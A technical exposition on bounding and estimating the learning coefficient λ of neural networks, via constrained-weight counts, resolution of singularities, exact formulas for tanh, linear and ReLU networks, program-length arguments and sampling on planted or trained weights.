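In a network with p = 113 and 500 hidden units, each needed unit has 339 weights and two symmetries. One multiplies the input weights by a factor and divides the output weights by its square. The other adds a constant to all the weights for the first input number and subtracts it from all the weights for the second. This doesn't change the unit's output, because exactly one weight of each kind is active. The two symmetries leave 337 constrained weights per needed unit. In a redundant unit, only the 113 output weights are constrained, because they must be zero.

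| Construction | Needed units | Constrained weights | Upper bound on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every weight | 500 | 169,500 | 84,750 |
| Eight units per frequency | 449 | 157,076 | 78,538 |
| Six units per frequency | 337 | 131,988 | 65,994 |

Even the lowest bound is probably loose. Rotating the phases of all the units at one frequency together frees two more directions per frequency, which lowers the bound by another 56, and there may be larger reductions that nobody has looked for. The whole addition table has only 12,769 entries, about a fifth of the bound, so the bound can't help forecast a crossover within that many examples.

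A poor construction can have many more parameters. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) describes one that works for any table of answers, with or without a pattern. It needs 2p² hidden units, which for p = 113 means 25,538 units and about 8.7 million weights.

A different activation function changes the count far more. Huang and Li (*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, 2025) prove that two hidden units are enough if each unit outputs the sine of its input and both numbers share one set of input weights. The two units can compute the sine and cosine of 2π(a + b)/p, and the output weights then give the highest score to the right answer. For p = 113 this network has 452 weights, so λ is at most 226 if the loss is measured relative to the network's own outputs. This bound applies only to that architecture, so it can't replace the 65,994.

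### Compiled and hand-coded transformers

A compiler can construct weights for tasks that are awkward to do with formulas. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates programs in RASP, a small language for operations on sequences, into transformer weights. It first works out which values each variable in the program can take, then turns operations on single positions into feed-forward layers and operations that move information between positions into attention heads. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, the vector that all the layers read from and write to.

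This layout is easy to read but wasteful. One of Lindner and colleagues' programs computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x", and its compiled model uses a residual stream with 14 dimensions, 12 of them for the input. They then trained a projection that compresses the stream into fewer dimensions while leaving the other weights alone. Six dimensions worked essentially as well as 14, so a count based on the compiled model includes more than twice as many weights connected to the stream as the task needs.

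Compression can also change the solution. After compression, a sorting program kept close to perfect accuracy, but its internal outputs no longer matched the original. The compiled model uses a separate direction for each target position, while the compressed one seems to store the position as a single number. A bound from the compressed model still applies to the task, but it describes a different algorithm from the one in the program. Tracr's models also leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most practical transformers, so anyone embedding one in a standard network has to add it and check that the model still computes the same function.

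People also write transformer weights directly. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. By April 2026 the hand-coded entries ranged from 197 parameters down to 10, and the smallest trained entry had 62. A bound based on the first of those hand-coded designs would have needed many revisions.

The contest's rules count a number once however many places in the network use it, so its totals are not values of d*. *TinyAdder*, for example, counts as nine parameters because it uses only nine distinct numbers across all its weight matrices, which pushes the rules, according to a comment in its code. In an ordinary transformer of the same shape, training adjusts every weight-matrix entry separately, so a forecast has to count each entry unless a symmetry leaves it free to vary. The contest also tests only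 about 10,000 of the 10²⁰ possible input pairs, so a design that passes could still fail on rare pairs. It would then not be a realising parameter, and the volume argument would not apply to it without changes.

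## Tightening the bound by analysing the singularity

Counting constrained weights gave λ ≤ 4 for the network with six tanh units and a target that needs two of them. The exact value is 17/6, or about 2.83. The bound is too high because it is based on moving each constrained weight by at most √ε. Near a degenerate setting, where several weights have to be non-zero together before the output changes, some of them can move much further than √ε while the excess loss stays below ε.

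Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, gives an example of a network with one input and one hidden unit that raises its input to the power k, so it computes b·aᵏ·xᵏ. When the target is zero, holding b within √ε of zero and leaving a free gives a count of one and a bound of ½. But if a is within ε^(1/(2k)) of zero, then aᵏ is within √ε of zero and b can be anything. The exponent 1/(2k) is λ. For k = 5 it is 1/10, a fifth of the counting bound. For any non-zero target, λ is ½ and the counting bound is exact.

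### Letting the spare input weights move further

The same thing happens with the four redundant tanh units. For small b, tanh(bx) is bx − (bx)³/3 + 2(bx)⁵/15 and so on, so together the spare units add

(Σ aᵢbᵢ) x − ⅓ (Σ aᵢbᵢ³) x³ + (2/15) (Σ aᵢbᵢ⁵) x⁵ − …

to the output, with each sum running over the four units. The excess loss stays of order ε if each sum is at most of order √ε.

Let the four input weights be of size ε^(1/10). Their fifth powers are then of size √ε, so the x⁵ term and all later ones are small enough whatever the output weights are. The remaining two conditions are on Σ aᵢbᵢ and Σ aᵢbᵢ³. The first sum contains a factor ε^(1/10), so its condition fixes one combination of the output weights to within ε^(4/10). The second contains a factor ε^(3/10), so its condition fixes another combination to within ε^(2/10). The other two combinations are free.

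Multiplying these ranges gives the volume. The four input weights together contribute 4/10 to the exponent, and the two combinations contribute 4/10 and 2/10, making 1 in all. The four weights of the needed units still contribute ½ each. The total is 3, so λ ≤ 3.

At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the counting argument holds each of four output weights to within 0.00001, leaving about 10⁻²⁰ of their combined range. The new region allows input weights up to 0.1 and holds the two combinations to within 0.0001 and 0.01. Its fraction is about 10⁻¹⁰, which is ten billion times larger.

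The size ε^(1/10) is not arbitrary, as other choices show:

| Size of the spare input weights | Exponent from the input weights | Exponent from the output weights | Bound on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| not small | 0 | 4 × ½ | 4 |
| ε^(1/14) | 4/14 | 6/14 + 4/14 + 2/14 | 3.14 |
| ε^(1/10) | 4/10 | 4/10 + 2/10 | 3 |
| ε^(1/6) | 4/6 | 2/6 | 3 |
| ε^(1/2) | 4/2 | 0 | 4 |

The first and last rows are the two arrangements that counting can find, with either the output weights or the input weights of the spare units held near zero. The bound is constant between ε^(1/6) and ε^(1/10), so every scale in that range contributes a comparable volume. The number of such scales grows like log(1/ε), which adds a logarithmic factor to the volume law and makes the multiplicity 2 at this crossing.

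### Blow-ups

Guessing a scale worked here because one scale fitted all four input weights. The systematic method is resolution of singularities, a change of coordinates whose existence Hironaka's theorem guarantees. Its basic step is a blow-up, which replaces a group of small weights by their common size and their ratios. If b₃ is the largest of the four spare input weights, we call it s and write b₄ = sβ₄, b₅ = sβ₅ and b₆ = sβ₆. This turns the crossing from a single point into the whole set s = 0, so paths that arrive from different directions end at different ratios and we can examine them separately.

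Converting volume in the new coordinates to volume in the old weights multiplies it by s for each ratio, so three ratios give a factor of s³. If the excess loss behaves like sᵏ and the volume factor is sʰ, the settings with excess loss below ε have s below about ε^(1/k), and their volume is proportional to ε^((h+1)/k). Each coordinate patch gives a candidate value (h + 1)/k, and the local learning coefficient is the smallest candidate over all the patches needed to cover the crossing.

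In the running example, we also divide the deviations of the four needed weights by s, which makes the volume factor s⁷. The output error is then s times a bracket that, at s = 0, contains the needed units' four rescaled deviations and Σ aᵢβᵢ. Wherever the bracket is non-zero, the loss behaves like s², so the candidate is (7 + 1)/2 = 4, the same value that counting gives.

The loss is smaller where the bracket vanishes, so we blow up again there, treating Σ aᵢβᵢ as a coordinate and dividing it and the four deviations by s. After two rounds, the loss scales like s⁶ and the volume factor is s¹⁷, which gives the candidate 18/6 = 3. The bracket now also contains Σ aᵢβᵢ³. Two more rounds, in which we divide that sum by s as well, give s¹⁰ and s²⁹, so the candidate is 30/10 = 3. The next two rounds give 44/14, which is larger. These candidates match the rows of the table, because a loss like s¹⁰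 stays below ε when s is below ε^(1/10).

An incomplete set of patches still gives an upper bound, because adding the missing patches could only lower the smallest candidate. Finding every patch is the laborious part, and *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) notes that no program for computing these exponents existed at the time.

### A bound as a shopping problem

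Yuki Kurumadani carried out these blow-ups once for a whole class of networks, in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*. These networks have N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs, with no biases and with normal noise of variance 1 on each output. The target needs H* of the hidden units, and the theorem bounds the local learning coefficient at the crossing where the other H − H* units have all their weights at zero.

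Kurumadani describes the bound as a purchase. The shopper has a budget of N(H − H*), the number of spare input weights, and wants M(H − H*) items, the number of spare output weights. Each power of x that appears in the activation function's expansion at zero has a shelf, and the power is the price of every item on it. For tanh the prices are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The stock of a shelf with price m is M times the number of distinct products of m inputs, repeats allowed. The shopper buys the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of one. Then

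2λ ≤ (M + N)H* + the number of items bought.

Each item is one condition on the output weights, like the two sums above. With six tanh units, one input, one output and H* = 2, the limit on the total size of the items is 4. One item of size 1 and one of size 3 add up to this limit, so 2λ ≤ 4 + 2 and λ ≤ 3.

With two inputs the result is different. Four spare units give a budget of 8. The first shelf has two items at price 1 and the second has four at price 3, so the shopper can buy all four items wanted, and the bound is the same as from counting. With ten spare units, the budget of 20 buys only 7.2 of the 10 items wanted, so the bound is tighter. The analysis helps only when the network has many spare units relative to its number of inputs.

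The theorem has several conditions:

- The activation function must be analytic and zero at zero, which rules out ReLU.
- A polynomial activation is allowed only if the target is zero.
- The inputs must be bounded, and certain functions of them must be linearly independent. For non-polynomial activations it is enough that the inputs have positive density around zero and that the needed units have non-zero input weights, no two equal or opposite.
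- The prior must be positive at the crossing.

The theorem doesn't cover the hand-built weights for modular addition, because their units square their input and their inputs are lists of zeros and ones. The scaling can still be done by hand. A redundant unit is harmless if its 226 input weights are within ε^(1/4) of zero, apart from a constant that can be shifted between the two numbers' weights. This condition adds 225/4 = 56.25 per unit to the exponent, compared with 56.5 for holding the 113 output weights near zero. Over 163 redundant units, the bound falls from 65,994 to about 65,953. Almost all of the bound comes from the needed units, which this scaling doesn't affect.

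### Spare units as copies of a needed one

It is better to place the four spare units' input weights near 3, the input weight of the second needed unit, than at the crossing at zero. If we write each as 3 + δᵢ and expand the output in powers of the δs, the terms without a δ act exactly like a change in the needed unit's output weight, and the terms with one δ act like a change in its input weight, so the needed unit can absorb both. The first remaining condition is on Σ aᵢδᵢ² plus a correction that is quadratic in the output weights, so the conditions have orders 2, 3, 4 and so on in the δs.

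The total to allocate is still 4, one for each δ. The quadratic condition uses 2, and the remaining 2 covers two thirds of a cubic condition, which makes 5/3 conditions in all. So 2λ ≤ 4 + 5/3 and λ ≤ 17/6. In terms of scales, the needed weights contribute 2 to this bound, the δs are of size ε^(1/6) and contribute 4/6, and the quadratic condition contributes 1/6.

For one input and tanh units, an exact formula settles whether anything lower exists. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, proved that the coefficient is a sum over groups of hidden units that share an input weight up to sign, and computed each group's contribution. For the running example the formula gives:

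| Where the four spare units sit | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|
| four different values, all non-zero and not copies | 4 |
| together at one non-zero value, not a copy | 3.5 |
| three at zero, one copying a needed unit | 3.08 |
| all at zero | 3 |
| two copying each needed unit | 3 |
| three copying one needed unit, one copying the other | 2.92 |
| all copying the same needed unit | 2.83 |

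The remaining arrangements all give values above 17/6, so the solution has λ = 17/6. The first row is the counting bound, which is exact at a typical setting.

The best arrangement also changes with width. Kurumadani calculates that, for tanh with one input and one output, copying is at least as good as placing the spare units at zero when there are up to nine of them. The two tie at nine. With ten, zero is better, with a count of 3.14 items against 3.2 for copying. For the activation eˣ − 1, whose prices at zero are 1, 2, 3 and so on, copying is never worse.

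These differences don't matter equally in a forecast. At 10,000 examples, going from 4 to 3 lowers the complexity term by 9.2 nats. Going from 3 to 17/6 lowers it by another 1.5, which is less than the constant that the formula omits in the polygon network.

### Linear networks, where the bound is loose

Kurumadani's bound equals the exact coefficient for tanh networks with one input, but it is too high for some networks with linear hidden units. Statisticians call this linear model reduced-rank regression. Its output is ABx, where B is the matrix of input weights and A the matrix of output weights. With d inputs, d hidden units, d outputs and a target of zero, the bound is d²/2. The exact value, which Aoyagi lists among four cases, is 3d²/8 for even d and (3d² + 1)/8 for odd d. For d = 12, the bound is 72 and the exact value is 54.

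Counting constrained weights and halving the total gives the exact value here if one starts from a better choice of weights. AB must be zero, and one way to achieve this is to set A to zero and leave B free, which constrains d² weights. Another is to give A rank d/2 and require B to send every input into the directions that A maps to zero. Matrices of rank d/2 form a surface of dimension 3d²/4, and B keeps d²/2 free directions. This constrains 2d² − 3d²/4 − d²/2 = 3d²/4 weights, and half of that is the exact value, 3d²/8.

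The theorem misses this because its proof considers only blow-up directions in which the relevant matrix of input weights has the highest possible rank. Kurumadani proves equality when the matrix reaches that rank in every direction, and leaves the other cases for future work. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) recommends the remedy used here, which is to work at points where the best settings form a smooth surface. The coefficient is easier to compute at these points. Each one gives an upper bound, and a better-chosen point gives a tighter bound.

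*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives exact learning coefficients for linear networks of any depth. For a target of rank r, the coefficient is r(inputs + outputs − r)/2 plus the coefficient of a network with r fewer units in every layer and a target of zero. The second term is zero if any layer has exactly r units. For a zero target and L square matrices of size d, with d divisible by L, the coefficient is (L + 1)d²/(4L).

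| Number of 12 × 12 matrices | Half of all weights | Exact λ for a zero target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 |
| 2 | 144 | 54 |
| 3 | 216 | 48 |
| 4 | 288 | 45 |

Adding layers lowers λ towards d²/4, even though it adds weights. The networks in every row can represent the same functions, so this clearly illustrates Skalse's point that λ is a property of an encoding and not of a function.

Aoyagi also reduces ReLU networks with one hidden layer to linear ones. The method divides the input space into regions in which a fixed set of units is active, discards units that are inactive for every input, and sorts the others into groups. Each group contributes the coefficient of a linear network with one extra input for the bias. For a target with one input, one output and two active units in separate groups, each group contributes 1 and an output bias adds ½, for a total of 2.5. This equals the counting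 bound for the ReLU version of the running example, so the bound is exact at settings where the spare units are switched off for every input.

The last result covers softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Its output depends only on the differences between scores, so the learning coefficient is the same as for a network with one fewer output, which returns each of the other scores minus the first.

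### What the rank at one setting guarantees

All the bounds so far are upper bounds. A lower bound comes from the Fisher information matrix. At a realising parameter, this matrix describes how sharply the excess loss curves in each direction, and its rank r is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upward. Software finds this same rank by differentiating the output. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) covers models where r is above zero but below the number of parameters.

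The local coefficient is at least r/2. Near the setting, we can choose coordinates so that the excess loss is a sum of r squares plus a remainder that depends only on the other coordinates. The remainder is never negative, because it equals the excess loss when those r coordinates are zero. Any nearby setting with excess loss below ε therefore has each of those r coordinates within √ε of zero. The volume of these settings is at most a constant times ε^(r/2), so its exponent is at least r/2.

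A lower bound for the whole solution requires the smallest rank among all the weight settings that implement it, which can be found in the running example. Any setting that computes tanh(x) + tanh(3x) must include a unit with input weight 1 or −1 and a unit with input weight 3 or −3, both with non-zero output weights. Changing these four weights changes the output in four independent ways, so the rank is never below 4 and λ is at least 2.

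The rank also gives an upper bound. In directions where the loss doesn't curve, its third-order part must also be zero, or the loss would be negative on one side. The loss therefore grows at most like a fourth power there, and those coordinates can move by ε^(1/4). With d weights and rank r, the bound is r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4. Graziani proves this for networks with polynomial activations, taking d as the number of weights minus the number of continuous symmetries, at settings with no degenerate units. At the crossing in the running example, the formula gives (12 + 4)/4 = 4, no better than counting, because it doesn't account for the sixth and tenth powers found using the blow-ups.

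Graziani's main theorem identifies cases where this kind of analysis is unnecessary. If every weight setting that computes the target has the highest rank the network can reach, λ is exactly half that rank. This holds even when the target is a singular point of the set of functions the network can represent, for instance where two branches of that set cross. λ can be lower only if the rank drops at some setting that computes the target. A forecaster can therefore compute the rank at the degenerate settings first, and try blow-ups only if it is below the maximum.

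### Very wide networks

The gap between counting and the true coefficient grows with the number of spare units. For a zero target, one input, one output and H tanh units, Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes the exact coefficient

λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2), where k is the whole part of √H.

When H is a perfect square, this is √H/2. That gives 1 for four units, as in the running example, and 50 for 10,000 units, where counting gives 5,000.

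Watanabe extends the result to N inputs and M outputs. For a zero target and H much larger than N and M, the coefficient is at most

(N/2) · (2M Hᴺ / (N − 1)!)^(1/(N+1)).

The bound grows like H to the power N/(N + 1), more slowly than the number of weights. Watanabe compares the fully trained network with one that keeps its input weights at random values and trains only the output weights. The second model is regular, its coefficient is MH/2, and its posterior never jumps from one solution to another as data accumulate. The bound is tight enough to show that training all the weights gives a lower coefficient, except when there is one output and many inputs.

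The formula is not tight. For two inputs, one output and 10,000 units it gives 585. Kurumadani's theorem gives 310 and counting gives 5,000.

Watanabe's own example needs more caution, because the formula holds in the limit of many hidden units and 10,000 isn't many for 100 inputs. With those sizes and 100 outputs, the paper puts the coefficient at no more than about 13,737, against 500,000 for the network with fixed input weights. But there are 171,700 distinct products of three inputs, so the spare units' cubic terms can't cancel as freely as the limit assumes. The older bound from which Watanabe derives the formula gives 170,000 for these sizes, and so does Kurumadani's theorem. In the theorem, a total of a million covers 10,000 items that count 1 each and 330,000 that count 3 each, and the coefficient is half the number of items. The result is about a third of the counting bound and twelve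 times the published figure. For networks with many inputs, as most practical ones have, it is safer to count item by item than to use the limiting formula.

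## Bounding complexity by the length of a program

Counting weights and analysing crossings both require explicit weights. Without them, we may still know a short program that does the task. If the network can run programs stored in its own weights, the program's length bounds the solution's complexity. Only the weights that run the program and those that store it have to be right, and the rest of the storage can contain anything. A shorter program leaves more storage free, so a larger share of all weight settings does the task. A lower bound on that share gives an upper bound on the solution's free energy.

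A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. This length is a number of bits, while λ is an exponent, so using one to bound the other requires a conversion.

### Converting between bits and λ

Singling out a region that holds a share V of the prior takes −log₂ V bits. By the volume law, singling out the settings within ε of the best loss takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits plus a constant, ignoring the multiplicity, so each halving of ε adds λ bits. A bound based on d* constrained weights is (d*/2) log₂(1/ε) bits plus a constant. At ε = 1/10,000, each constrained weight adds 6.6 bits to that bound, and a solution with λ = 60 takes about 800 bits plus the constant.

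*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind about codes. A sender and a receiver share a network architecture. To transmit n examples, the sender first names a distribution that the network can represent, chosen from a grid with spacing about 1/n, and then encodes the examples with it. Distributions that occupy more of the parameter space get shorter names. The whole message is longer than the ideal one by λ log n − (m−1) log log n nats, plus a bounded term. The theorem assumes independent examples, a true distribution that the network can represent exactly, and a minimum probability for every outcome.

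Urdshals and colleagues also compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights until the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated λ could be compressed less. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over a large part of training. This supports the sampling estimates, which can't be checked directly because nobody knows the true λ of such models. But the compression test requires a trained network.

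Murfet gave a related argument in a forum discussion. It starts from weights whose loss is within ε of the best and refines them to within a smaller tolerance η, halving the tolerance at each step. Each step takes about λ bits, so the refined weights need at most about λ log₂(ε/η) bits beyond the description of the first ones. For λ = 60, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about 400 bits. This count does not include the bits needed to find the first weights.

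In both arguments λ is the number of bits per halving of the tolerance. A program's length is a fixed number of bits, so it can't determine λ on its own. Suppose a network stores a 1,000-bit program in weights that range from −1 to 1, and take the tolerance to be 1/n:

| How the network stores the program | Contribution to λ | Cost at n = 10,000 (nats) | Cost at n = 1,000,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
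| One bit per weight, each weight within √ε of its value | 500 | 4,605 | 6,908 |
| One bit per weight, only the sign matters | 0 | 693 | 693 |
| All 1,000 bits as the digits of one weight, which the output depends on smoothly | ½ | 698 | 700 |

The second arrangement needs units that turn any positive weight into a 1 and any negative weight into a 0. The output of ReLU units changes continuously, so they can do this only outside a narrow band around zero. Keeping the stored weights out of that band adds little complexity, but the units' own weights are constrained, so the arrangement greatly reduces complexity only if the network applies the same few units to every stored bit.

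### Bushnaq's argument

Lucius Bushnaq sketched a link between program length and learning in networks in *Proof idea SLT to AIT* (February 2025) and developed it more fully in *From SLT to AIT* (2025), where AIT stands for algorithmic information theory. *From SLT to AIT* starts with Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian learning over programs instead of weights. Every program of T bits for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, has the same prior probability. If the shortest program that generates the data has C bits, the remaining T − C bits can be anything, so at least 2^(T−C) of the 2^T programs generate the data. That is a share of at least 2^(−C), so the prior favours short programs even though it is uniform. A Bayesian learner's total expected error, over any number of examples, exceeds the unavoidable part by at most C bits.

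Limiting the machine's running time and memory makes the learner computable. The bound still holds for any program that fits within the limits, with that program's prediction error added.

For networks, Bushnaq replaces the programs with weight settings drawn uniformly from a box. He fixes some weights w* that predict well and a tolerance ε. Let C(w*, ε) be −log₂ of the share of the box whose log-probabilities, in bits, differ from those of w* by at most ε on every possible input and label. After N examples, the learner's total expected error in bits is at most

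C(w*, ε) + Nε + the total expected error of w*.

The proof discards the weights outside that region. Inside it, each example's probability is at least 2^-ε times its probability under w*, which gives the term Nε. The bound holds at any sample size and doesn't require the inputs to come from a fixed distribution, so it also covers a network that receives new kinds of input after training.

Because the weights must match w* on every input, not just on average, C(w*, ε) should be at least as large as −log₂ V(ε). The first version of *From SLT to AIT* had this the wrong way round, and the revised version corrects it. The difference can be large. In a classifier whose only weight is the log-odds of the label, the log-probabilities stay within ε only if the weight moves by no more than about ε, so C grows like log₂(1/ε). With ε = 1/N, the bound grows like log₂ N. The model is regular with λ = ½,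 so the free energy grows only half as fast.

This part is proved, but it still requires weights w*. To get a bound from a program, Bushnaq needs a second step that replaces C(w*, ε) with the length of the program plus a term for building the machine that runs it inside the network. Learning with networks would then differ from learning with programs by little more than a change of programming language. He states the second step as a conjecture and thinks it is false for architectures in general, since his definition of a network also covers families of polynomials. Recurrent networks and transformers that feed their own output back in can simulate a machine with limited time and memory. Even for transformers he didn't find a proof, because it is hard to stop unused weights from interfering with the computation whatever their values. His constructions kept multiplying the program's length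 by a factor greater than one.

He gave an explicit version of that factor in the comments on the February sketch. If each weight has f bits and the residual stream has width d, the cost in bits is, up to a constant,

f × [interpreter weights + (9/2 + 5d/2) × program length].

The interpreter weights simulate the machine. Bushnaq called the construction inefficient and hoped to reduce the factor to 1, but had no proof. In December 2025 he added a note that the sketch contained many mistakes and that the later post replaced it. The later post doesn't give the formula, so the formula is only a rough guide to the overhead. For weights with unlimited precision, he expected ½ log n to replace f. The bound on λ would then be half the bracket, which is the counting bound for a network that contains an interpreter.

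### Murfet's objection

Murfet objected that program length and λ affect learning at different orders. If the hypotheses form a countable list, a prior that gives each one a probability of 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, adds at most K bits to the total error. If they form a continuous space, the prior affects only the constant term, while λ multiplies log n. Murfet saw no clear reason to focus on the smaller term and thought program length had a central role only because the hypotheses were assumed to be countable.

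Bushnaq replied that he doesn't put program length into the prior. He uses a uniform prior over weights, and a shorter program leaves more of them free. Each freed weight saves f bits, so the program's contribution grows with the precision instead of staying constant. This matches the first row of the table above, where each stored bit constrains at least one weight. The other two rows show that a network could also store the program so that its length affects only the constant.

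By the end of the exchange they agreed on something like λ ≤ K, with K scaled by the overhead. Bushnaq accepted that describing λ as "sort of" Kolmogorov complexity had been misleading. A network may have a simpler way of doing the task than simulating a machine, and then the best λ is lower than the bound from the program's length. They didn't settle whether many bits can share one weight. Bushnaq had expected this to be easy but found it less straightforward when he tried.

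### Programs as points in a continuous space

*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) proves that program length bounds λ for a different kind of model, a space of noisy Turing machine programs. The code of a Turing machine is a table that gives, for each symbol and internal state, the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. The paper replaces each entry with a probability distribution. With three symbols and four states, this gives a space with 84 dimensions, and ordinary programs are its corners. Entries that a program never uses can vary without changing the output, so Kolmogorov complexity gives an upper bound on λ. Murfet thought the same proof might work for Bushnaq's transformers.

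*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows that λ also depends on how a program responds to errors in its code. The machine that simulates the program may misread an entry each time it reads one. Near a correct program, the excess loss behaves like a polynomial in the weights that control these errors. The exponents of each term in the polynomial give a point. Murfet and Troiani prove that λ ≤ 1/l, where l is the value of s at which the diagonal (s, s, …, s) enters the smallest convex region containing these points and everything above them in every coordinate. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, l = 4, so the bound is ¼, which is the exact value of λ.

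Length alone can be a misleading guide to the bound. Suppose a program depends on one entry, which it misreads with probability a. The excess loss then behaves like a² and the bound is ½. If the program depended on three entries that all had to be right, the bound would be 3/2. Suppose instead that it stores three copies of the same entry, misread with probabilities a, b and c, and takes a majority vote. The output is wrong only if at least two copies are misread, so the excess loss behaves like (ab + ac + bc)² and the bound is ¾. This part of the code is three times as long as with a single copy, but the bound is only one and a half times as high. Murfet and Troiani prove a general version of this, in which error correction removes low-order terms from the polynomial and so lowers the bound.

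Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different λ. Kolmogorov complexity can't distinguish them because it is a property of the function. An objection like Skalse's applies here, since λ also depends on the simulating machine, how the noise enters and the time limit. Murfet and Troiani warn that lower-order terms may matter a great deal for programs, so λ alone may not determine which program the posterior favours at realistic sample sizes.

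### A claimed proportionality

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, claim that λ and Kolmogorov complexity are proportional for modular arithmetic, so that minimising one is mathematically equivalent to minimising the other. The claim concerns a surrogate model, not the transformers they trained, for which it would let us convert a program length into λ. The surrogate has a table of p² coefficients, one for each pair of frequencies of the two input numbers. They use half the number of non-zero coefficients as a proxy for λ, and the full number multiplied by the bits needed to store a coefficient's position and value as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity. The two proxies are proportional because both are multiples of the same count.

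The proxy is p²/2 for a solution that memorises and p/2 for one that computes the rule, or about 4,700 and 49 for p = 97. Zhang and colleagues say that it is an upper bound in the regular case, that the true λ can be much smaller, and that it isn't a calculation of λ for the transformer. The surrogate's output is a weighted sum of fixed functions that are linearly independent over the full table of input pairs, so if all the coefficients can vary, the model is regular and λ is the same for every solution, however many coefficients are zero. The proxy differs between the two solutions because Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on non-zero coefficients to the objective.

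Their account of the crossover also conflicts with their formula. They write that the memorising solution has the lower free energy at small n, and the rule at large n because the logarithmic term eventually dominates. But the rule's loss term grows in proportion to n, faster than any multiple of log n. With p = 97, a loss gap of 0.01 and a penalty of ½ log n per non-zero coefficient, the free energies at 1,000 examples are about 32,500 for memorising and 345 for the rule. At ten million examples, they are about 75,800 and 100,800. The rule therefore has the lower free energy at small n and the higher at large n, unless its loss gap disappears during training, which the formula doesn't describe.

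Their measurements on a 48-layer transformer are separate from this argument. They sorted the weights into four levels, cut the weight matrices into 4 × 4 blocks and estimated the length of the shortest program that could produce each block. The total estimated length fell sharply as the network began to generalise. This is evidence that the generalising weights are more compressible, but it doesn't show how to convert bits into λ.

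### When a program-length bound is useful

The network has to be able to run the program. A fixed-depth feed-forward network can't loop, so Bushnaq suggests that its λ relates to something more like circuit complexity, the number of elementary operations in a circuit without loops. Compiled transformers are an intermediate case, because they need no general interpreter. Counting their weights will usually give a tighter upper bound on λ than storing the program as data, but it takes more work.

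The overhead of storing a program in the weights raises the upper bound. Suppose the accurate solution from the worked crossover, with λ = 60, corresponds to a 200-bit program, and the network's residual stream has width 64. Bushnaq's February formula gives 164.5 weights per bit, or 32,900 in total, so λ could be as high as 16,450 before counting the interpreter. At that value, the predicted crossover would move from 42,600 examples to about 28 million. With a width of 768, each bit takes about 1,900 weights, so an 8-kilobyte program would use all 124 million weights of a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2. For longer programs, half the parameter count is a tighter bound.

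Much more compact storage is possible in principle. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves that for looped transformers whose weights have a fixed number of bits, the smallest weight norm that computes a function, in units set by the precision, approaches K/log₂ K as K grows. For a million-bit program this norm is about 50,000, and the number of non-zero weights can't exceed it. But most of the information lies in which weights are zero. Those zeros have to stay in place, so they count as constrained, and the bound on λ doesn't fall to half the number of non-zero weights, or 25,000. Musat's preliminary analysis also suggests that the posterior under common priors, such as a Gaussian, is unlikely to match one that favours short programs. A short program therefore guarantees that a solution with small weights exists, but that solution may occupy little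 of the prior.

A program-length bound is most useful when the program stays short as the task grows. A program for addition modulo p gets about one bit longer each time p doubles. The one-hidden-layer construction with six units per frequency needs about 3p hidden units with about 3p constrained weights each, so its number of constrained weights roughly quadruples when p doubles. For large p, program length could give a much lower bound for a looped network that reads its inputs digit by digit, even with the interpreter's contribution included. That bound doesn't apply to the one-hidden-layer network, because it can't run the program.

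## Measuring the coefficient on a small example

Weight counts and program lengths give upper bounds on λ, and the true value can be far below them. We can also estimate λ by sampling on a small version of the task. The sampler needs weights to start from, so we must either write them by hand or use a problem small enough for training to find them.

### Planted weights and trained weights

Planting a solution means copying its hand-built weights into the network and choosing values for the spare units. In the tanh network with six hidden units, the local coefficient ranges from 17/6 to 4, depending on the input weights of the spare units. A forecaster should therefore plant the solution with several settings of the spare units and use the lowest reliable estimate.

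If the hand-built weights are slightly off a minimum, a brief run of gradient descent with a small learning rate usually corrects this. The run should use exactly the same loss as the sampler. If gradient descent includes weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the sampler doesn't, the resulting weights won't be at a minimum of the sampler's loss. Long training can replace the hand-built solution with a different one.

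Polishing is unnecessary if the network's own outputs replace the training labels. Furman and Lau did this for linear networks during training, and the estimate rose each time the network moved to a solution of higher rank.

A formula or compiler may also put very large weights in one layer and very small ones in the next. In a ReLU network this imbalance doesn't change λ, but it slows a sampler that takes equal steps in every weight. Furman and Lau got the same estimate when they varied the imbalance between two layers over eight orders of magnitude, but they had to set the step sizes for each layer by hand. Rebalancing the layers before sampling is simpler.

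The alternative to planting is to shrink the task, for instance by reducing the modulus or the sequence length, until ordinary training finds the solution. This shows where training leaves the spare units, which we would have to guess when planting. In their main tests on linear networks, Furman and Lau report accurate estimates both at planted weights and at weights they had trained for 50,000 steps. If training doesn't find the solution at any size, planting is the only option.

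High accuracy doesn't prove that the intended solution is present, as Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting program showed. Four checks help:

- Run every possible input, including those outside the training set, where a memorising solution fails.
- Compare the weights with the formula after allowing for symmetries. For modular addition, each unit should have a single frequency, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ should be close to zero.
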